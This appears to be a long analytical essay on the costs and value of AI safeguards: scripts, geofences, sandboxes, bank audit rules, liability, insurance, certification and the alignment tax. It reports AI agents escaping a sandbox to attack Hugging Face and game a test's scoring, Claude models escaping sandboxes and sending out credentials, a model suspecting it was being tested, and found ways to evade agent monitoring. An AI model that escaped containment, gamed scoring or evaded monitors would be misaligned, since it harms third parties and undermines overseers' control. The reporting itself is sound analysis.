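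Salesforce's main remedy is Agent Script, a language for writing steps that an agent must follow. The model still interprets the customer's request and words the reply, but it can't skip a step such as verifying the customer's identity. Without that, a Salesforce representative said in Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025), "it's not an agent you can use at scale". Such a rule makes the failure rarer, which lowers f in the formula for N, whereas a refund cap reduces the loss when the failure happens, which lowers L.

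But Salesforce also found that a rule can be too strict. In Salesforce's *The “Intern” in the Machine*, Joe Inzerillo recalls a service agent with such a broad brief that it recommended competitors' software to Salesforce's own customers. The company then banned it from mentioning any other company's product, which made it useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Salesforce eventually replaced the ban with a looser instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee.

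Inzerillo compares today's agents to interns, who start with a script and get more freedom as they prove themselves. Agentforce was on track for more than $500 million in annual sales when The Decoder reported on it, but that figure doesn't show how much customers value the script. Salesforce also has an interest in saying that language models need one, since it sells the script and buys the models from other companies.

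### Robotaxis inside a boundary

Robotaxi companies made a similar bet before language-model agents existed, by keeping each car inside a *geofence*, a boundary it may not cross. Within the geofence, the company can map the streets in detail and test its cars there repeatedly. A crash inside the geofence costs as much as a crash outside it, so the main benefit is fewer crashes, meaning a lower f. If f gets low enough, the company can do without a human driver, by far its largest supervision cost.

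Alphabet's Waymo now operates in 15 US cities (Joshua Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates from state data that it gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone in September 2026. Remote staff still help a car about four times per 100 rides.

General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, also kept its cars within geofences, but it failed. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because regulators believed the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of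 expansion and growing competition.

Tesla has tried to depend less on local preparation. Its cars use cameras and less detailed maps instead of the laser sensors and detailed maps Waymo uses, which makes them cheaper. *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！* (刘, 2026) reports that Tesla's unsupervised service covered the whole Austin metropolitan area in June 2026, but with only about 20 cars. Texas had 42 registered Tesla robotaxis and 577 Waymo ones at the time. Tesla has since expanded to eight cities in Texas and Florida (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*), but in October it had just 34 cars for its new Houston area (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*).

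Tesla also geofences its service areas. Since all three companies used geofences, geofencing can't explain why Waymo is so far ahead. Waymo grew out of a project that Google began in 2009, which gave it a long head start. It also raised $16 billion in February 2026, uses more sensors, and never had as serious a conflict with its regulators as Cruise did. Tesla's small fleet suggests that permission to drive across a whole city is worth little until the cars are reliable enough to run there in large numbers.

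Waymo's recent history also shows how a restriction can reduce ridership. Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026. According to Hubbard, its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, then rose by 24% in September after freeway access returned. Other things, including a larger service area, may have contributed to the rise. Waymo is expanding its service area as fast as it can. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company announced all of that new coverage within a week in October.

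The geofence made it possible to sell driverless rides, but passengers are paying for the ride and would presumably prefer a larger area. It is still unclear whether the business will make money. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and some smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026.

### When the limits fail

A firm that drops its approvals because it has a sandbox is relying on the sandbox to hold. If the sandbox fails with probability q when the agent does something dangerous, the expected loss from each dangerous action in the earlier example is

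(1 − q) × $500 + q × $10,000

This is $785 at q = 3% and $4,300 at q = 40%. An escape could also cost more than $10,000, since nobody is watching.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

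Most businesses don't ask their agents to hack anything, so an agent that matches invoices is much less likely to do this. But the number of agents involved should worry any firm that runs many copies of one model. If one copy finds a gap and can tell the others, a thousand agents may fail together, and the firm's losses will be far more concentrated than it would expect from an average. The victim was also a third party, and a buyer has little reason to pay for a sandbox that protects other companies.

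Ordinary products have had smaller failures. Anthropic says Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and that outsiders showed how data could leave Claude Cowork through a connection the sandbox was supposed to allow. It also warns that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions.

Newer models may be less likely to try to break out of a sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Anthropic tested several models in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%. These figures measure how often a model crosses a boundary that it is able to cross, so they show an improvement in the model and don't estimate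 q for a sound sandbox. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because Mythos 5.2's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Even a well-behaved model needs a sandbox. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions that looked like a routine task. Claude sent secret credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, Claude had no obvious reason to refuse. Only limiting its access to files or the network would have stopped it. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with a well-behaved model in a sandbox.

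## Audit trails, liability and insurance

Examiners and courts may later ask a bank or hospital what its AI system did and why. If the bank or hospital has to be able to answer, a system that keeps no records should be worth nothing to it, however capable the system is.

Banking is a good test of this claim, because US regulators have told banks how to check their models since 2011.

### What a bank has to show

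The 2011 guidance came from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance called on banks to review each model at least once a year and to get evidence from vendors about how they had developed their products.

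On April 17, 2026, the regulators replaced it with looser guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets no schedule for reviews and accepts that vendors may keep their code, data and methods secret. It leaves out generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), banks won't face supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance.

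Bank regulators can still act against unsafe or unsound practices, and they expect banks to choose suitable controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that they had begun to raise AI in routine examinations by June 2026. In September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and document lists for examiners (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). On November 4 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the term it now uses for all AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements but shows what examiners may consider.

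Suppose a bank following the OCC's framework wants an agent to process personal loan applications. It first writes down what the agent is for, which data it may use, which actions it may take, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. The bank then rates the risk by what could go wrong, not by how advanced the model is. The OCC's example is that a simple agent able to start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The rating helps the bank decide how much testing the agent needs and whether a person approves each decision or only monitors the agent. Once the agent is running, the bank watches for rare, harmful failures as well as average performance. Its records let internal auditors and examiners confirm that the bank is following these steps.

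This process gives the bank another reason to restrict the agent. The bank can justify lighter testing and oversight for an agent that only drafts decisions for a loan officer than for one that approves loans itself. Restricting the agent therefore lowers K, the cost of supervision.

Records lower K too. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 applications a month and saves the bank $100 on each before compliance costs. Compliance staff spend $5 per application on the file if the agent logs its work, and $60 reconstructing what happened if it doesn't. The agent is then worth $95,000 a month with logs and $40,000 without them. Without logs, it would be worth nothing only if reconstruction cost at least $100 per application or were impossible.

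The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants turned down by a US lender to the specific reasons. A bank that can't find out why its agent refused someone therefore can't lawfully let the agent make refusals. Even a complete log of the agent's actions may not be enough, because the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. This requirement rules out using such an agent for loan refusals, but not for most of the other work a bank might give it.

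British banks face firmer expectations. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The law firm TLT describes the principles as not specific to any technology but designed to cover factors relevant to AI. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, says they have "enforcement bite". The regulator widened their use in *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026), which told these banks to judge their stress-test models by the same principles.

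Demand for records will probably grow. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people familiar with the matter who said banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks. A supplier without logs may lose a bank's business. But any serious supplier can add them, so they are unlikely to earn a supplier much extra once its rivals have them too.

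### Who pays when AI is wrong

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

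Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and found the airline responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot had linked to the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Under this ruling, a firm can't cut its supervision costs by relying on customers to check its chatbot's answers.

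The case is a better argument for accuracy than for audit trails, because Moffatt had kept a screenshot and a log from Air Canada would only have confirmed it. Other missing evidence did hurt the airline. It never produced the contract terms it relied on. It also gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 each way.

Logs help a firm when its system was right and the customer misremembers, but they help the customer when the system was wrong. A firm with a reliable system therefore gains more from keeping good records than one with an unreliable system.

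C$812 is a small loss, but a chatbot can repeat a mistake to everyone who asks. If 1,000 passengers had received the same answer and lost the same amount, the damages alone would have been about C$651,000. Whether a firm in Air Canada's position can recover any of this from its AI supplier depends on their contract.

In a more recent case, California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. OpenAI was running its own test, so there was no customer to share the blame. If California wins, AI companies will have a stronger financial reason to contain their agents, whether or not customers would pay for containment.

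US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a report by MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited in American Banker. But few people had used generative AI in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

### What insurers cover

A firm that fears such claims can try to insure against them. The premium replaces an uncertain loss with a known cost, which a cautious buyer values even though the insurer charges more than the average loss.

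But ordinary business insurance may not pay. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Insurers can use them to exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI, or only a narrower group of claims that includes defamation. The Gallagher Re and MIT report also found significant gaps in standard policies.

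Some companies now sell insurance specifically for AI. Armilla, a Canadian firm, launched a policy in 2025, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did in Armilla's initial assessment. It could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, for example, but the owner would still bear the cost of the original 5% of errors. The policy therefore covers an unexpected rise in f, the rate of uncaught failures in the formula, but not the expected failures.

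The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties insurance to a safety standard. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in areas such as security, reliability and data privacy, according to Zeltser in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The standard also covers problems that older security certificates leave out, such as *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Certified companies have an audit every year and technical tests every quarter.

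ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get an insurance policy through AIUC-1. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks, and that the policy covers the actions of voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. A retailer worried about a case like Moffatt's can therefore buy an agent that comes with insurance. This is probably the most direct way a supplier has turned safeguards into something to sell, although it is unclear how many customers ElevenLabs has won as a result.

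There is little public evidence that safeguards lower premiums. The ElevenLabs policy shows that certification can help a company get insurance, but not that it makes the insurance cheaper. In theory, safeguards should lower premiums because they reduce expected losses. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance each year of a $5 million loss. Its expected annual loss is $50,000, and an insurer that adds 50% charges $75,000. If safeguards halve the risk and the insurer adds the same percentage, the premium falls to $37,500. The firm would gain from any safeguards that cost less per year than the $37,500 it saves.

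But the insurer has to know that the safeguards halve the risk. If it insures 1,000 firms with them and 1,000 without, it should expect five claims a year from the first group and ten from the second. If the safeguards did nothing and both groups averaged ten claims, chance would still produce a gap that large about three years in ten. The insurer would need several years of claims to find out whether the safeguards work, and by then the firms would be using different models. Simulated attacks give an answer sooner, but an insurer still has to guess how well they predict real losses. No premium would be enough to cover the largest catastrophes.

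### The market for lemons

Buyers, like insurers, have difficulty telling safe systems from unsafe ones. The economist George Akerlof described the consequences of this kind of problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), with used cars as his example. Because sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, good cars can disappear from the market.

Suppose half of all suppliers sell a safe AI system and half sell an unsafe one.

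| System | Worth to the buyer | Cost to supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | $100 | $80 |
| Unsafe | $50 | $30 |

If buyers could tell safe systems from unsafe ones, both would sell at a profit. Since they can't, they will pay at most the average value, $75. At that price the safe supplier loses $5 on each sale and leaves the market, even though buyers would have paid the full cost of a system they knew was safe. Buyers then realise that only unsafe systems remain, and the price drops to $50.

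This doesn't always happen. If more than 60% of suppliers are safe, the average value is above $80 and the safe suppliers can stay, although they earn less than they would if buyers could recognise them.

Buyers of AI can also learn more than buyers of used cars, because they can try a system on their own work before relying on it. Such trials work well for finding common errors but are prohibitively expensive for rare ones. To be 95% confident that a system fails on fewer than one job in 10,000, a buyer would have to check about 30,000 jobs and find no failures. The lemons problem is therefore worst for rare, expensive failures, where safeguards would be most valuable.

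Akerlof's argument is about differences that matter to the buyer. Whether a model blocks virology questions doesn't matter to a chain of shoe shops, so better information about the block can't make the chain pay more.

### Certificates and outside evaluators

A certificate can solve the problem if it is hard enough for an unsafe supplier to get. Suppose it costs $5, and every safe supplier passes. If no unsafe supplier passes, certified systems sell for $100, and safe suppliers cover their $85 costs.

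Now suppose that every supplier applies, and a share q of the unsafe ones pass as well. The average certified system is worth

(100 + 50q) / (1 + q)

This falls below $85 once q is above 43%, and safe suppliers leave the market as before. So a certificate can be useful even if it is wrong fairly often. But it will attract unsafe applicants, because an unsafe supplier with more than about an 11% chance of passing will find it worth paying $5 to try.

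Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, gives reasons why AIUC-1 could be too easy to pass. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so a company decides which of its products to certify. It also chooses its own auditor, and auditors want repeat business. In some areas that call for judgment, a company can meet the requirements with documents alone. Above all, AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, was also an early investor in AIUC, and Anthropic's models may power some of the agents AIUC certifies.

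The best reply is that AIUC would have to pay when agents it had certified failed, whereas the rating agencies had no such stake. The quarterly tests also examine the agent itself, not just the company's paperwork.

This reply is good, but weaker for rare failures. Suppose AIUC could earn $50,000 by certifying and insuring a doubtful agent. If there is a 2% chance of a $1 million claim, the expected loss is $20,000, so AIUC would expect to make $30,000. It would lose money on average only if the chance were above 5%. Its incentive to reject such agents would be weaker still if it passed much of the risk on to other insurers, or if the policy excluded the worst outcomes.

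Zeltser advises buyers to treat the certificate as useful evidence, check which agent and model versions it covers, and ask for the latest quarterly results. Buyers can find certified suppliers easily. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that keeps a public register of technology suppliers, announced that companies on the register could display an AIUC-1 mark. The Alliance considers the standard a strong fit for regulated industries such as health care and finance. Zeltser thinks customer demand would be the clearest reason for a supplier to get certified, so sales to those industries will be a good test of whether the certificate is worth having.

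Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large developers of advanced AI to have independent audits every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028, when developers will probably have replaced today's models. They apply to the companies that build the models, so a bank will learn little from them about whether its own loan agent works properly.

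Anthropic and OpenAI have already given outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

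Close access can uncover problems that a customer would never see. Before that agreement, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. It also reports that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models train by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

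Redactions limit what outsiders can learn from this work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, the assessor, found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgment because they can't check it themselves. Bank examiners also have a legal right of access, whereas METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it is examining.

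## Whether safety training makes a model better or worse

Safety training changes the model itself, unlike a refund cap, a sandbox or an audit, so it can affect work that has nothing to do with safety. Training a model to refuse requests for bomb recipes might also make it slightly worse at algebra. That would hurt every buyer, including a chain of shoe shops that never makes dangerous requests, just as an improvement in algebra would help every buyer.

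AI companies train language models in stages. *Pretraining* teaches a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The result, called a *base model*, has absorbed a lot of information but is bad at following instructions. *Post-training* then teaches it to answer questions, do what users ask and refuse some requests. Most safety training happens during post-training, although researchers have begun to move some of it earlier.

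### The alignment tax

The *alignment tax* is what a developer loses in performance, money or time by making a system safe, compared with an otherwise equal system that it did not make safe. For performance, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

If a model scores 70 on a general test before safety training and 66 afterwards, the alignment tax is 4 points. If it scores 73 afterwards, the tax is −3 points, which is a negative alignment tax.

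Under some definitions, a researcher could find that safety training makes a model worse but never that it makes it better. *SAVeR²* (2026), for example, counts a fall in a model's reasoning score as a tax and any other result, even a rise, as no tax.

Before these formulas, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the term for the whole extra cost of building an aligned AI instead of an unaligned one. He distinguished getting developers to accept the tax from finding ways to reduce it. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic measured the tax in language models and found that simple alignment methods did not make large models perform worse. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits their work as the first study of the tax.

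OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, gave a more mixed result. OpenAI trained it with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. People preferred a small InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. But the training lowered scores on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing pretraining text back in, though Sun and colleagues note that this takes more computing power.

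Later that year Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, published the essay "Distinguishing three alignment taxes", which separated the tax into lower performance, higher development costs and a longer wait before release. One can rise while another falls. InstructGPT was a much better product than GPT-3, but Leike estimated that RLHF had made up 5–20% of its total cost.

### AE Studio's case for a negative tax

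AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* argues that safety work can make AI more competitive. AE Studio is a company that does alignment research, and its argument goes roughly like this:

1. Competition to build more powerful AI is too strong to stop, so developers will tend to avoid safety methods that make their models worse.
2. Some methods that researchers invented for safety make models better.
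3. Developers will adopt those methods out of self-interest, whether or not they care about safety.
4. Governments and companies should therefore fund the search for more of them, so that the most capable models are also the safest.

The claims about competition and self-interest are plausible. Anthropic cited its competitors when it gave up its commitment to pause. The argument depends mainly on whether safety methods make models better.

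AE Studio's main example is RLHF, which the leading companies all use because they could not compete without it. AE Studio quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper that found "our alignment interventions actually enhance the capabilities of large models". The same paper found that RLHF made small models worse on many tests, so the gain seems to depend on model size.

AE Studio also lists ten research papers, but most of them are weak evidence for the claim. Six are about getting answers right, for example by training a model to criticise wrong solutions or to check each step of its own reasoning. Companies would want this even if nobody worried about safety. Another paper averages a model's parameters from before and after RLHF, which only limits a loss. AE Studio concedes that not every technique will have a negative tax.

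Its historical analogy has a similar problem. The F-16's designers insisted on keeping the fighter light, which many military leaders thought naive, and the result was a better aircraft that air forces around the world bought. But low weight helped the F-16 do what its buyers wanted, while a block on virology questions doesn't help a vaccine maker do its work.

A related idea is the *alignment windfall*, an investment that a company expects to raise its profits within 3 to 12 months and also help align very advanced AI. One candidate is a research assistant that splits each question into small steps. The steps make it easier to supervise, and researchers will pay for answers they can check. Because the definition is based on profits instead of test scores, a method can be a windfall even if it lowers some scores, as RLHF did. But a company that finds a windfall has a reason to hide it from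 competitors, so good safety methods may spread more slowly than the argument implies.

### Objections and answers

In RLHF, the people who compare answers usually prefer ones that are both useful and harmless, so the training rewards both. Critics argue that the usefulness explains why the model improves. If a company told these people to ignore harm and reward only usefulness, its model would probably do at least as well on ordinary work, and it would refuse fewer requests. The commercial success of RLHF is good evidence that buyers value usefulness, but little evidence that they value refusals that mostly protect other people.

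Supporters of the negative tax grant that a technique as a whole should not be credited with one if a small change in its aim would remove the safety and keep the gain. They hope for methods whose safety itself makes the model more capable, so that even a greedy company would have to keep it. For example, an AI that treated other people's interests as part of its own goals might be both safer and better at working with people. Such methods are possible, but RLHF is not one of them, and the hope rests on a prediction about future research.

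Even a technique that makes a model both safer and more useful may slow it down slightly. An agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it should make fewer mistakes, but also checking whether the action is ethical takes a little longer than checking only whether it will work.

Critics also point out that "alignment tax" has several meanings. It can mean the average effect of safety work on a model's usefulness, or how much harder it is to build a safe, very powerful AI than a dangerous one. Suppose the dangerous AI is five years away and the safe one is eight. A safety method that speeds up all AI research might shorten these to four and seven. The method makes AI more useful, so the tax is negative in the first sense, but the dangerous AI still arrives three years before the safe one, and everyone has one year less to prepare.

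Supporters accept this, and say they don't welcome every capability gain from safety research. They want methods that change which kind of system is easiest to build, so that a company that cares only about capability chooses the safer design. In the example, that would mean cutting more from the eight years than from the five.

The remaining objection is that the money spent on safety training might have improved the model more if spent elsewhere. Suppose a company spends $10 million on safety training and its model's score rises by 2 points, but spending it on better data would have raised the score by 3. The company has given up a point, so by this measure the tax is positive even though the model improved. Supporters answer that a safety method may be the best use of the money for some capabilities. That could be true, but an improvement after safety training isn't enough to show it.

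### What to compare the model with

Most of this dispute is about the baseline. Some invented scores on a general test show how much it matters:

| Model | Score | Tax of safety training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety-trained model | 60 | |
| Base model | 50 | −10 |
| Same training without the safety part | 63 | 3 |
| Same budget spent in the best available way | 65 | 5 |

The safety part of the training lowered the model's score by 3 points. The full training raised the score 10 points above the base model's, but without the safety part it would have raised it 13. Comparing the trained model only with the base model therefore makes safety training look like a 10-point gain.

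A developer deciding whether to restrict its model should compare the restricted model with one given the same training minus the restriction. The base model is a poor baseline because hardly any business wants to buy one. Comparing the restricted model with the best use of the budget is also fair, but much harder, since nobody knows for certain what the best use was.

Daniela Amodei has claimed that training Claude on ethical principles made it more capable. To test this, Anthropic would have to train a second Claude with the same effort but without the principles, and compare the two on ordinary work.

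These comparisons usually measure only the side effects of safety training. A maths test contains no dangerous questions, so it won't detect the direct loss of usefulness to a customer whose request the model refuses.

### A reasoning model that forgot how to reason

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found that safety training made *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, much less capable. Their main test used s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it for five passes on 1,000 examples of harmful questions. One version of the examples included a long chain of thought, and the other had a short, fixed thought followed by an immediate refusal.

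| Model | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on long safety examples | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before it was trained to reason. The long examples lowered its reasoning score by 7 points and removed only half of the harmful answers.

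Results varied between models. After training on the long examples, a reasoning model from DeepSeek lost only 1 point on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

These comparisons are of the same model before and after training, so they don't show how much of the damage came from the safety content. Perhaps a model trained on 1,000 short thoughts learns to stop thinking early, whatever the thoughts are about. Training on harmless questions with equally short thoughts would have tested this. The much smaller loss from the long examples fits this explanation, although *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites another study in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off.

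What counts as harmful is also debatable. One of the paper's examples of a harmful question is what the "f word" is in Spanish, but a company that translates film subtitles would want the model to answer it.

### Why the cost can be close to zero

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a geometric explanation of when safety training should be expensive. A language model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety and capability each correspond to a direction in this space, and that training can move the model's representations by at most a distance B. If the angle between the two directions is α, the largest safety gain S that is possible for a given change in capability C is

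S = C cos α + sin α √(B² − C²)

Suppose B is 1 and the angle between the safety and capability directions is 120°, so that they partly conflict. If the developer trains the model straight towards safety, the safety gain S is 1 and the capability change C is −0.5. If it allows only changes that leave capability alone, S is 0.87 and C is 0, so it avoids the capability loss by giving up 13% of the safety gain. At 170°, the same policy would leave it with only 17% of the gain.

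At an angle of 60°, pushing straight towards safety gives S = 1 and C = +0.5. Safety training would then improve capability, so the tax would be negative.

Young summarises the overlap as a tax rate, which for a single capability is cos² α. Squaring removes the sign, so the rate is 25% at both 60° and 120°, although safety helps capability at 60° and hurts it at 120°. Young describes angles near zero as the hardest case, but by the equation, safety and capability rise together at those angles, and the hardest case is near 180°. The rate is better read as a measure of how closely safety and capability are linked.

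In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are usually close to 90° apart, so Young expects accidental conflicts to shrink as models grow. Conflicts that come from the task itself should remain, because chemists and poisoners need some of the same knowledge. If this is right, safety training will eventually make a model hardly any less useful to the shoe shops, but it may always make one somewhat less useful to a chemical company. Young ran no experiments, and the theory covers only small changes to a model's average behaviour.

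Two training methods rely on similar geometry. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, start from the fact that much of a model's work consists of multiplying inputs by tables of numbers. Call one of these tables W. The researchers ran 1,000 maths, coding and common-sense examples through the model and recorded the inputs, K, that reached W. They then allowed safety training to make only changes Δ for which ΔK = 0. It follows that

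(W + Δ)K = WK

so W treats the recorded inputs exactly as it did before. In practice this is approximate, because the method has to disregard directions that the general examples use only slightly.

The additional safety training barely changed the models' general performance. The average score on seven general tests went from 58.9 to 59.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 43.6 to 43.0 for Llama 3 8B. On ALERT, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the success rate fell from 8.6% to 0.8% for Qwen and from 3.8% to 1.0% for Llama. Both models' makers had already post-trained them, so these results measure only the effect of adding more safety training.

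Some of the trade-off remained. When Niu and colleagues protected the model's behaviour on a larger number of general examples, it kept more of its general ability but became less safe, because the safety training had fewer directions in which to change the model.

Niu and colleagues also ran something close to a fair comparison, using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In one version the better answer was the safer one, and in the other it was the more helpful one.

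| Average on seven general tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before extra training | 58.9 | 43.6 |
| DPO for helpfulness | 58.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO for safety | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The safety version did slightly better than the helpfulness version on both models, which is technically a negative tax. But both versions of Llama lost about 5 points, apparently because of the extra training itself, whichever goal it had. A developer who saw these results would not give Llama the extra training, so the safety version's lead over the helpfulness version matters little.

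Sun and colleagues apply the geometry to each step of training. They use a small set of general examples to find the directions that would change the model's helpfulness or truthfulness, then remove the part of each safety update that lies along them. On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary two-stage safety training lowered the average of six general scores by 5.1 points, while their method lowered it by 1.9. On Llama 3.1 8B, the drops were 6.3 points with ordinary training and 1.4 with their method.

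The headline "average gain" of 43% on Qwen could mislead, because it mixes safety scores with general ones and so is not a negative tax. The method also lengthened training, in one test from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, so it lowered what Leike calls the performance tax but raised the development tax.

### Putting safety into earlier training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to the right baseline by training models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). One model learned from ordinary text, and another learned from the same text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well.

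The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to itself. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time and the other model 9%. On topics the artificial documents had not covered, the figures were 40% and 6%. The researchers also tested both models after identical post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The figures were then 34% and 9% on the topics the documents had covered.

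The safer model averaged 45% on seven general tests, compared with 49% for the ordinary one. Adding the documents only near the end of training reduced the loss to about 2 points. Tice and colleagues call the loss minimal. The 4-point loss is small compared with the safety gain, but it is about a twelfth of the ordinary model's score. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score dropped from 66% to 55%.

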